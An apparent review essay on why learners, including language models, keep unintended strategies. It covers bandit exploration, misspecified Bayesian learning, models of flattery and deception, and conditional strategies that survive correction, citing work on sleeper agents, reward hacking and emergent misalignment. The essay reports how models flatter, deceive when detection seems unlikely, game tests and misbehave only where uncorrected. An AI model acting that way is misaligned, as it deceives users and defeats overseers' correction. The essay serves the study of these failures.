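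In a bandit with two arms and noisy rewards, *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) finds that too little exploration can reduce reward far more than too much, both for UCB and for posterior sampling. Exploration matters less when there are many options. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) compares posterior sampling with greedy methods, which choose whatever has done best so far. Over 5,000 rounds, posterior sampling did better with few arms, but the greedy methods had caught up when there were 50. With 400 arms, one greedy method earned 398 less reward than always choosing the best arm would have, and posterior sampling earned 444 less. Presumably a greedy learner with that many arms soon finds one that is good enough. This helps a designer who cares only about reward, but it is less helpful to one who wants the intended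 strategy, because a good enough option may well be another unintended one.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

So far, learning has meant changing a network's weights or a Bayesian learner's beliefs. A trained network can also learn while its weights stay fixed, if it has a memory or can read a record of what it has done. It takes an action, receives the result, and adjusts its later actions in the same episode.

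Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that training can make this kind of learning close to Bayes-optimal. If each training episode presents a new task drawn from a mixture of tasks, the network that earns the most reward has to infer which task it faces and balance testing options against collecting reward, as an ideal Bayesian would. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim on small networks with memory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their tasks included two-armed bandits with new reward probabilities in every 20-step episode. After training by policy gradient, the networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the Gittins index, a method that computes the best possible choice in such problems. Mikulik and colleagues could also translate the networks' internal states into the statistics that the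 ideal Bayesian keeps, such as counts of wins and losses, and use those statistics to reproduce similar behaviour.

Such a network's prior comes from the mixture of training episodes, so a well-trained network can stop testing for the same reason as the ideal Bayesian. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 in only 10% of the training episodes and 0.1 in the rest. With a discount of 0.9, the best possible network never tries honest work, and more training of the same kind only brings a network closer to that behaviour. A designer who wants the network to test honest work has to raise the share of episodes in which it yields 0.9, here to above 14.3%, or reduce the reward lost by trying it.

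Mikulik and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same kinds of task. Language models learn mostly from text, so a similar result for them needs separate evidence.

### Whether language models test alternatives

Most tests of exploration in language models describe a bandit problem in words and show the model the results of its earlier choices. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma2 models 50 steps with ten arms. The models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried about 65% of the arms, and the smallest model tried about 40%. All three mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten steps. When asked to work out the UCB totals, the largest model identified the right arm 87% of the time. Yet it chose the best of the arms it had already tried almost three times as often as the arm with the highest UCB total.

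Having the models try every arm once at the start was the most effective remedy. The largest model then did nearly as well as UCB, so it could use the information once it had it. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for untried arms also helped, raising the share of arms a model tried from 50% to 70%.

Language models can also settle on the worse option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to give a task to, for 50 rounds. In most runs they committed to one peer within a few rounds, and often it was the worse one. Rothschild's shop sometimes settles on the worse option too, so this doesn't by itself prove bad reasoning. But trying the other peer early sacrifices little when so many rounds remain, and the UCB algorithm mostly found the better peer when given the same choice.

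Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times in each run. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time and the models ran on the least random settings, 90% to 97% of runs stuck to one planet for at least 80% of choices. After a loss, the models switched only 3% to 9% of the time. A Bayesian learner with no initial preference would switch if the first trip ended in a loss, since the other planet would then look better. Staying with one planet didn't reduce the models' rewards, because the planets were equally good. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models collected close to the maximum, but they almost always visited X first anyway. The experiment didn't include the more worrying case, in which the model's default choice is the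 worse one. The models also had to answer with a single character, so they couldn't reason before choosing.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports poor choices of tests even when testing gave up no reward, so a rational learner's wish to avoid losing reward can't explain them. People and language models pressed buttons to find the one that showed red 90% of the time, while the other three showed red half the time. The presses earned nothing, and only the final answer counted. An ideal player succeeds 68% of the time, and people averaged about 61%. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from poor choice of evidence by only 3 points. Several models matched or beat people at inference, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button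 to press.

In a language model, the wording of a problem can act like a dogmatic prior. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25. Regret ran from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. When the best arm was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the problem. With accurate labels it was at most 0.03. Misleading labels mostly had little effect on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but its regret reached 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes with misleading descriptions.

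A model that has learned from ordinary text can reasonably trust a label like "Highest", because such labels are usually accurate there. But it does worse by not checking, when trying each arm once would have settled the matter. The models explored much more when rewards were negative, even though the differences between the arms were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have a prior that rewards are positive, so a negative reward makes the untried arms look better. Warning the models about the labels and telling them to explore also helped when the labels were misleading, but usually hurt performance when they were accurate. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

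Telling a model to explore doesn't guarantee that it explores well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and acted on it, but how strongly they stated this intention did not correspond to how much information they gained. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found language models more useful for suggesting options to try when there are very many options with meaningful descriptions. All the models they tested did worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past results. For the coding assistant, this suggests letting the model propose strategies and using a method such as UCB to decide how often to test each one.

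## Bayesian learners whose model of the feedback is wrong

Most of the Bayesian learners in the previous section gave the truth some weight but failed to learn it because they stopped testing. When a learner's model is misspecified, every hypothesis it considers is false. Even if it tests every strategy forever, it can become confident in one of these hypotheses and keep a bad strategy because that strategy looks best under the false belief.

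Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes misspecification from two milder kinds of uncertainty. A learner facing risk knows the probability of each outcome. A learner facing ambiguity has several models and trusts that one of them is right. Under misspecification, all of the learner's models may be wrong.

### Confidence in the least wrong hypothesis

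Suppose half of the coding assistant's honest solutions pass the tests, but the assistant considers only two possible pass rates, 30% and 60%. It gives them equal weight, makes 100 attempts, and passes 50 times. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each fail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The final odds are about 800 to 1. The assistant is almost certain of a false hypothesis, and further attempts will make it more certain.

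In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed where such a learner ends up. Its posterior gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth, and the measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

K(θ) = Σ Q(y) · ln [Q(y) / Q_θ(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y, Q(y) is the true probability of an outcome, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under hypothesis θ. K is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise.

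Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short derivation for two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds after t observations are the starting odds multiplied by t likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average term in that sum approaches a difference between two values of K. The odds of θ₁ against θ₂ therefore change roughly in proportion to

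exp(t · [K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)]).

In the example, K is 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.020 for the 60% one, and exp(100 × 0.067) is again about 800.

An assistant that only updates by Bayes' rule can't detect the mistake, because the rule only compares the assistant's hypotheses with one another. Detecting it takes a separate check of whether the data fit any of those hypotheses. For example, if the pass rate really were 60%, 500 passes in 1,000 attempts would be more than six standard deviations below the expected 600.

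A learner with a false belief can still choose well. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate on extra income rises as she earns more, but who thinks that rate is constant. She learns the right rate for the income she earns, so she works the optimal amount. Another worker assumes that the rate on extra income equals her average rate, which is lower, so she works too much.

### When behaviour chooses the evidence

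Berk's learner only watches. For a learner that acts, how well a hypothesis fits depends on the learner's strategy, so Esponda and Pouzo weight the distance by how often the learner does each thing. If σ(s) is the probability that it uses strategy s,

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(s) · K(θ | s),

where K(θ | s) is the distance between the true outcomes of s and those that θ predicts. A strategy that the learner never uses has no weight in this sum, so the data say nothing about it.

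One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the comment has no effect. A poor performance is usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one, because extreme results are rare. The instructor doesn't consider this and credits the change to her comment. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, her best-fitting belief is that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by the same amount. She then starts to criticise some above-average performances too, although she faces a penalty for unfair criticism. She still uses both kinds of comment regularly, so her mistake doesn't come from a lack of testing. As the penalty approaches zero, she ends up criticising everyone.

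A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a strategy σ that some belief μ supports in two ways:

- σ earns the highest expected reward for a learner who holds the belief μ.
- μ gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ), the ones that best fit the data σ produces.

In a game, every player has to meet both conditions. If the players' hypotheses include the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium, described in the previous section, where beliefs are right about everything that actually happens. If the players can also learn from the data what would happen under every other strategy, it is a Nash equilibrium, where each player has correct beliefs and chooses the best strategy given those beliefs.

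Some learners can't settle on any single strategy. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and sells on average 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. She assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but every line she considers is too shallow to fit both figures. If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line predicts that 10 units would sell at a price of 10, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting line implies that 2 is the more profitable price, so she lowers it. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 2 35 times out of 36. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists if such mixtures are allowed.

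They also prove that if players maximise their immediate reward and their payoffs are subject to small random changes, any behaviour they settle into is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses a version of the equilibrium for problems in which actions also change the situation the learner faces next.

### Strategies that some belief could justify

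Behaviour may never settle, so Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, define a wider set of strategies that can last. An action is *rationalisable* if it belongs to a set in which every action is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. In symbols, let Γ(B) be the set of actions that are best under some belief over the hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ), for some mixture σ of the actions in B. The rationalisable set is the largest B for which every member of B is also in Γ(B). With a finite list of actions, one can find it by elimination:

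1. Start with every action.
2. For each possible mixture of the remaining actions, find the hypotheses that best fit the data the mixture would produce.
3. Keep an action if it is optimal under some belief over those hypotheses for at least one mixture, and remove it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to remove.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action a learner takes infinitely often is in this set, whether or not its behaviour converges. If the set contains only one action, the learner converges to it. But the set may include actions that no learner takes infinitely often.

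### A model of flattery

In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the flattery in its 2025 GPT-4o update to a change in the rewards. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a learner can also flatter because its model of the people who rate it is too simple.

In one model, a user says something mistaken. The learner can flatter the user by agreeing or be honest by correcting the mistake. A rater then approves or disapproves. Let f be the true approval rate for flattery and h the true rate for honesty. The learner's goal is approval, but its hypotheses have a single parameter θ. It assumes that flattery gets approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a rater who usually approves of both or of neither.

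If the learner flatters a share x of the time, its best-fitting belief is

θ* = x · f + (1 − x) · (1 − h).

This is the share of its answers that count as evidence for flattery, either because the rater approved of flattery or because the rater disapproved of honesty. The learner flatters if θ* is above 0.5 and is honest if θ* is below 0.5. Whether f and h lie above or below 0.5 gives four regions:

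| Approval of flattery (f) | Approval of honesty (h) | Belief θ* after only flattery | Belief θ* after only honesty | What lasts | Choice with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | flattery | flattery |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | honesty | honesty |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | either | honesty |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | neither alone | honesty |

In the top row, every mixture of answers leads to a belief above 0.5, so the elimination removes honesty in its first round. In the next row, the elimination removes flattery. The wrong model does no harm in either row, because the learner chooses what a learner with a correct model would.

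When f is 0.6 and h is 0.9, the learner can get stuck. A learner that only flatters sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and keeps flattering. A few trials of honesty would end a self-confirming equilibrium that had the same result, but they don't change this learner's behavior. If it is honest 10% of the time, θ* is still 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it expects 45% approval for honesty even though the rater approves of 90% of its honest answers. The learner makes this mistake because it uses one number to explain both kinds of answer and most of its data come from flattery. θ* falls below 0.5 only if the learner is honest more than 20% of the time.

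The trap can also keep a learner honest. If flattery wins approval 90% of the time (f = 0.9) and honesty 60% (h = 0.6), a learner with a correct model will flatter. A learner with the wrong model that starts out honest sees 60% approval, wrongly concludes that flattery would get 40%, and stays honest.

When f is 0.2 and h is 0.4, a learner that has only flattered comes to believe that honesty is better, and one that has only been honest comes to believe that flattery is better. Xu and colleagues call this a two-step cycle with no equilibrium, but that is true only of pure strategies. Esponda and Pouzo's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, which here is to flatter 25% of the time. A Bayesian learner that remembers all its data would keep switching, but its belief would stay close to 0.5 and its overall share of flattery would approach 25%, even though honesty earns twice as much.

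The threshold is 0.5 only because the learner assumes that the two approval rates add up to 1. If it assumed that they added up to 1.4, the threshold would be 0.7. The two rates do add up to 1 when a rater compares a flattering answer with an honest one and picks a winner, as raters often do in training language models. The learner's model is then right, and the stuck and cycling regions disappear. The trap occurs only when the rater judges each answer separately and the learner ignores this.

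Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematical model to hallucination, replacing flattery with a fluent false answer and honesty with a true one.

### A model of deception

Their second model concerns risk. A learner can be honest and earn 10 for certain, or deceive and earn 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Deception pays if the probability of being caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45.

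The true probability is above 0.45, so honesty is the better choice. But the learner can only hold beliefs within a fixed interval. If it deceives, its belief moves to the point in that interval closest to the true rate. Xu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- An *overconfident* learner has an interval entirely below 0.45, for example from 0 to 0.1. Even if its deception fails every time, its belief stops at 0.1 and it continues to deceive.
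- A *conflicted* learner has an interval on both sides of 0.45, for example from 0.1 to 0.6. Honesty is the only pure equilibrium, but deception is still rationalisable.
- A *pessimistic* learner has an interval entirely above 0.45 and is always honest.

The conflicted case shows that the rationalisable set can include strategies that would not last. Deception survives the elimination because a learner that is always honest never learns the detection rate, and so could believe it is low. But a Bayesian learner that repeatedly acted on this belief would be caught often enough to raise its estimate of the rate above 0.45, and would then stop deceiving.

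In Xu and colleagues' model, deception depends on both the shape of the belief space and the size of penalties, although their highlights say it depends on the first rather than the second. An overconfident learner doesn't respond to the true detection rate, because it can't believe in a rate above 0.1. It does respond to the penalty, because it knows the penalty exactly and the threshold depends on it. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 90/1,100, or about 0.08, so a belief of 0.1 is enough to deter deception and the learner becomes conflicted. Any penalty above 800 has this effect. Only a learner certain that it would never be caught could ignore every penalty.

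In the earlier example, the coding assistant no longer gained from gaming the tests once d(1 + c) exceeded 0.2, where d was the reviewer's detection rate and c the penalty. Suppose the assistant can't believe that d is above 0.1. Raising the true detection rate from 30% to 90% then doesn't change its behavior, but raising c above 1 makes it stop gaming the tests. A designer who has improved detection without success would still have reason to try a larger penalty.

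### Experiments with prompted models

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They kept each language model's weights fixed and, instead of training it, put a record of its last ten choices and scores in the prompt. The experiments totaled more than 30,000 runs and 1.5 million interactions.

In the flattery experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. The prompt told it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check its history for what had earned reward. The researchers tried a 10-by-10 grid of values for f and h, ran each combination ten times for 50 steps, and counted the model's choices in the last ten steps.

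When honesty scored above 0.5 and flattery below, the median rate of flattery was close to zero in all six families. When flattery scored above 0.5 and honesty below, the models flattered almost all the time. Flattery rates varied widely when both scores were high, and the models switched most often when both were low. Xu and colleagues take these results as confirmation of the four regions.

The pattern fits their theory, but it also fits much simpler ones. The variation among high scores is pooled over many settings, and flattery scores higher in half of them, so even a learner with a correct model would flatter in some settings and not in others. A learner could also produce the switching without any model of the rater. If it repeated its last answer after a success and changed it after a failure, it would switch on 69% of steps when f is 0.2 and h is 0.4, but on only 16% when f is 0.6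 and h is 0.9. Xu and colleagues report no comparison with such a learner. A better test would hold f at 0.6 and h at 0.9 and make the model answer honestly 10% of the time. A learner with their one-parameter model would keep flattering, while one that tracked the two scores separately would soon stop.

The deception experiment used the payoffs above and raised the true detection rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers wrote each model's beliefs into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. They told the overconfident model that it was optimistic, put the risk of being caught below 10%, and rarely changed this estimate even after failures. They told the pessimistic model that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority. The conflicted model had to estimate the risk from its own results and keep the estimate between 0.10 and 0.60.

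The overconfident models deceived nearly 100% of the time, even when detection was certain. The pessimistic ones almost never did, even when nobody would catch them. The conflicted models deceived less as the probability of detection rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45. These results mostly show that the models followed instructions. The instructions also gave the overconfident model the role of a hacker and the pessimistic one that of a cautious researcher, so belief wasn't the only difference. The experiment doesn't show that training produces such fixed beliefs, and it didn't test penalties larger than 100.

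### Whether language models meet the assumptions

The theory assumes that a language model has a particular kind of world model, one that treats approval as a single scale from honesty to flattery. Xu and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent space and time internally, that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the state of the board, and that agents able to handle a wide range of tasks must contain some model of their environment. None of this implies that a language model represents approval on a single scale. Xu and colleagues chose that assumption because it was simple and representative, and they didn't test it. Networks can keep track of two rates at once, as those of Mikulik and colleagues did. One could test a language model by showing it a record that contains only honest answers, then asking it to predict approval for honest and flattering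 answers. If good results for honesty didn't lower its prediction for flattery, the one-scale assumption would be wrong for that model.

The theory also assumes that the learner chooses its actions by consulting its model of the feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because its update uses no belief about the rater. With f at 0.6 and h at 0.9, an exact softmax policy gradient converges to always choosing honesty, however slowly. The trap is therefore more plausible for a learner that reasons about its rater while its weights stay fixed. Even then, the learner may not act on its conclusions, as Schmied and colleagues found with Gemma2.

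The equilibrium predictions also require beliefs to settle, and ten observations are too few for that. Take a learner that has the one-parameter model and remembers its last ten steps, and suppose flattery is approved with probability f = 0.6 and honesty with probability h = 0.9. If the learner has only flattered, there is about a 17% chance that fewer than five of its last ten answers were approved. Its belief then drops below 0.5 and it tries honesty. If it has only been honest, the chance that at least six of its last ten answers were disapproved is about 1 in 7,000. Such a learner would soon leave flattery and rarely return, although both behaviors are stable in the equilibrium analysis. Experiments with a ten-step memory therefore can't test long-run predictions, even for learners that fit the theory perfectly.

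Selection might also remove a bad model of the rater. The learner stuck on flattery earns 0.6, while one that tracked the two rates separately could earn 0.9, so training that favours higher earnings should favour the richer model. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies competition in which people with different models play games and the models with higher actual payoffs spread. A wrong model can sometimes spread in a population that has the correct one. For example, a player who thinks that the outcome depends only on her own strategy may in effect commit to a strategy, and her opponents then adapt to it in a way that benefits her. Test suites and most raters don't adapt to the learner in this way, so a wrong model doesn't have this advantage with them. But selection can favour the better model only if some learner in the training run has it, and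 there may be none.

### Whether changing the rewards is enough

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on rewards and have to shape the learner's beliefs, which they call *Subjective Model Engineering*. Their results are less decisive. In the flattery model, they prove that rewards make the system safe if and only if the rater approves of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. This condition is stricter than rewarding honesty more than flattery, but a designer who controls the grader can meet it. They call this approach brittle because approval rates may differ in a new context, which is a reasonable concern for a learner that keeps learning from its users after release.

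In the deception model, the system is safe only if the learner's whole belief interval lies above the threshold. The payoffs determine the threshold, so a designer can change them to move it below the interval. For the conflicted learner, whose interval starts at 0.1, a penalty above 800 makes honesty the only rationalisable choice. Raising the reward for honesty from 10 to more than 80 has the same effect with the penalty left at 100. No finite penalty works for a learner that can believe the risk of being caught is zero, although such a learner would still stop deceiving if it was caught often enough.

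Changing the beliefs also has drawbacks. The pessimistic learner is safe because it can't learn that a risk is low, so it would also refuse a risky action that was permitted and worthwhile. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, building a risk-assessing module that can't output a low probability, adding more examples of failure and caution to the training text, or disabling the parts of a network that represent the chance of detection. For the flattery model, a less drastic change would be to let the learner hold separate beliefs about the two approval rates, which would make the learner's model correct.

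A learner could also allow for all its models being wrong. Formenti studies players who judge each option by its expected reward under unfavourable departures from their models, giving larger departures less weight. More informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that such players can get stuck on, but making the players more averse to uncertainty has no consistent effect. This suggests showing the coding assistant the results of individual tests, or a reviewer's reasons, rather than making it more cautious about a bare pass or fail.

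## Correction that changes behaviour only where it is given

A learner that tests every strategy and has an accurate model of its grader can still keep an unintended strategy if the grader corrects it in only some of the situations where it acts. Suppose a reviewer reads the coding assistant's programs on only one project and marks stored answers as wrong. The assistant can stop storing answers on that project and keep storing them on every other. Its strategy is then conditional, meaning that it depends on some recognisable feature of the situation.

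### What correction in one setting leaves elsewhere

Call the reviewed project setting A. Before the review starts, the assistant has weight on three strategies. The reviewer then marks every stored answer in A as wrong. If those marks change the weights as evidence does under Bayes' rule, the result is this:

| Strategy | Weight before | Weight after correction in A |
|---|---|---|
| Always U | 0.90 | 0 |
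| U except in A | 0.09 | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90 |
| Never U | 0.01 | 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10 |

The assistant now behaves perfectly in A, but the chance that it uses U in any other setting has fallen only from 99% to 90%. Further correction in A won't lower that chance, because the two remaining strategies act alike there.

The softmax policy gradient does worse, because it favours whichever of two equally rewarded strategies started ahead. Suppose an assistant with the same starting weights trains only in A, where U earns 0 and honest work earns 1. By the time "always U" has fallen to 1%, "U except in A" outweighs "never U" by about 240 to 1. "Never U", the fully intended strategy, then has a weight of about 0.4%, which is less than it had before correction.

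These results depend on the starting weights. If "never U" had started at 0.09 and "U except in A" at 0.01, the chance of U elsewhere would have been only 10% by Bayes' rule. A preference for simple strategies favours "never U", because an exception makes a strategy longer to describe. But an assistant that already uses U everywhere may need to change less to add one exception than to give up U.

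The assistant also has to recognise A to learn "U except in A". If the reviewer reads a random tenth of all programs, and nothing in a task shows whether its program will be read, the assistant can't make an exception for the reviewed ones. Correction then removes "always U" and leaves only "never U". Moving the reviewer from project to project is less effective, because correction in a second setting, B, rules out "U except in A" but not "U except in A and B".

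### Responses that come back after extinction

Animals show a similar pattern. In the basic experiment, an animal hears a tone followed by a shock until the tone alone frightens it. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the animal stops reacting, a procedure called *extinction*. The fear often returns. It can return with time, when the animal hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened, or after a shock without the tone. *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, a review of these experiments, describes evidence that extinction adds new learning that depends heavily on context, rather than destroying the original learning.

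Older learning models have trouble explaining these results because they store a single association between the tone and the shock, which extinction reduces, leaving nothing that could return. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, proposed instead that the animal uses Bayesian inference to work out which hidden situation, or *latent cause*, produced each observation. In their model, the animal learns about each cause separately and can always add another.

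A simplified version shows how this works. An animal has had ten trials with a tone and a shock in a black box. It then hears the tone in a white box, and no shock follows. Suppose a known cause has a prior weight equal to the number of trials it has explained, here 10, and a new cause has a weight of 1. The old cause has always come with a black box and a shock, so it gives the white box a probability of 1/12 and the missing shock 1/12, if the animal counts one imaginary trial of each kind. A new cause gives each of them 1/2. The probability of a new cause is then

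(1/11 × 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/11 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 10/11 × 1/12 × 1/12) = 0.78.

The animal mostly learns that a new situation, the white box, is safe, and its learning about the old situation hardly changes. Back in the black box, the old cause is again more probable, and it still predicts a shock with probability 11/12. If the first trial without a shock had taken place in the black box, the probability of a new cause would have been only 0.25.

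This explanation implies that a gradual change should work better than a sudden one, because it never surprises the animal enough to suggest a new cause. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested this by slowly reducing the share of tones that came with a shock. The fear didn't come back after a delay or after a reminder shock. It did return after ordinary extinction, and after a control schedule in which the share of tones with a shock rose during extinction. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* simulates ordinary extinction, with 10 trials of conditioning and 80 of extinction. The simulated learner infers a new situation as soon as the shocks stop, and its response briefly returns after a delay.

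An older explanation, *stimulus sampling theory*, involves no inference about causes. As *The computational nature of memory modification* describes it, the theory treats a tone as a collection of small elements that change randomly over time. Extinction acts only on the elements present at the time. After a delay, some of the original elements return, still carrying the old association. On either account, correction changes only what the animal associates with the conditions in which it took place. The experiments on language models below don't try gradual correction, so we don't know whether it would also help those models.

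### Models built with conditional strategies

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models with known conditional strategies to see what reward would do to them. In the simplest case, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters, Alice and Bob, answering multiple-choice questions. Each question had the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

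The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to Gemma's 0.65 before any of this training. Its accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were identical. The model still had the knowledge it needed, since it was using that knowledge under label A. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

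The result held in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. In a larger version, the model began with 20 characters, each answering questions with three of six labels. Rewarding correct answers on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered exactly those, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to 0.

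The experiment with cutoff years also tested repeated correction, with each round of reward selecting the strategy that answered that year's questions. None of the model's strategies answered questions labelled 2027, so its accuracy on those stayed at 0% throughout. Barzdukas and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole. A developer who regularly retrains a model on its most recent tasks would see every round succeed and the next year's tasks fail. The researchers suggest removing signs of the date from prompts to make it harder for a model to base a strategy on the year.

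The researchers call these models existence proofs. The experiments prove that a real network can do well on everything it trains on and fail completely on the same questions under another label. They also show that training can select among whole strategies without changing what those strategies do. They can't show how often ordinary training produces conditional strategies, because the researchers built those strategies into the models. The starting mixture also had no character that answered every question. In the earlier example, this means "never U" started with a weight of zero, whereas an ordinary model would probably give it at least a little weight.

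An earlier constructed example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Barzdukas and colleagues, undesired behaviour from fine-tuning persisted through later reinforcement learning when the training prompts didn't contain the phrase that triggers it. That later training failed to remove the behaviour, whereas in the Alice and Bob experiment training on one label destroyed good performance on the other. A model might also behave well in training because it recognises that it is being trained.

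### Conditional strategies that nobody built in

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar pattern without a planted trigger. A model that learned to game its tests in environments from the company's production training also began to misbehave more broadly. Safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in *agentic* tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists more diverse safety training among the mitigations that worked. We would expect this from the three-strategy example, since correction in more kinds of setting leaves fewer possible exceptions.

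Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in more detail in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with many good ones.

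Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% were.

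After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 almost always answered ordinary questions well. When the prompt told them to write their answers inside a Python template, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The helpful conversations correct the model only in chat, so they are evidence against "misbehave everywhere" but not against "misbehave where there is code". A learner that follows Bayes' rule would therefore end up with the second strategy.

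Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template but far below the rates from the mixtures. The correction evidently spread well beyond chat. The three-strategy example doesn't allow for this, but a real network's strategies share parameters, so correcting one can weaken others.

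Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction that excuses the bad behaviour during training, can also leave that behaviour in place under some conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model mostly behaved well without an instruction, but even harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant" led to misaligned answers that the original model didn't give under the same instructions. The model may tie its bad behaviour to the presence of such an instruction as well as to its meaning.

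The problem was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the researchers repeated the exact training instruction, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also prevented any misalignment under a similar instruction and under one with the opposite meaning. This helped another model, Qwen3-32B, less.

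### Singling out users who reward bad behaviour

In these experiments, the correction covered too few settings. A conditional strategy can also earn the most reward because graders differ. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users approve of flattery every time and of honesty half the time, while the other 98% approve of honesty 80% of the time and of flattery 20% of the time. An assistant that is always honest gets approval 79.4% of the time, and one that flatters only the 2% gets it 80.4% of the time. The second assistant scores better by identifying those users, and a designer who looks at average approval would see a change of one percentage point.

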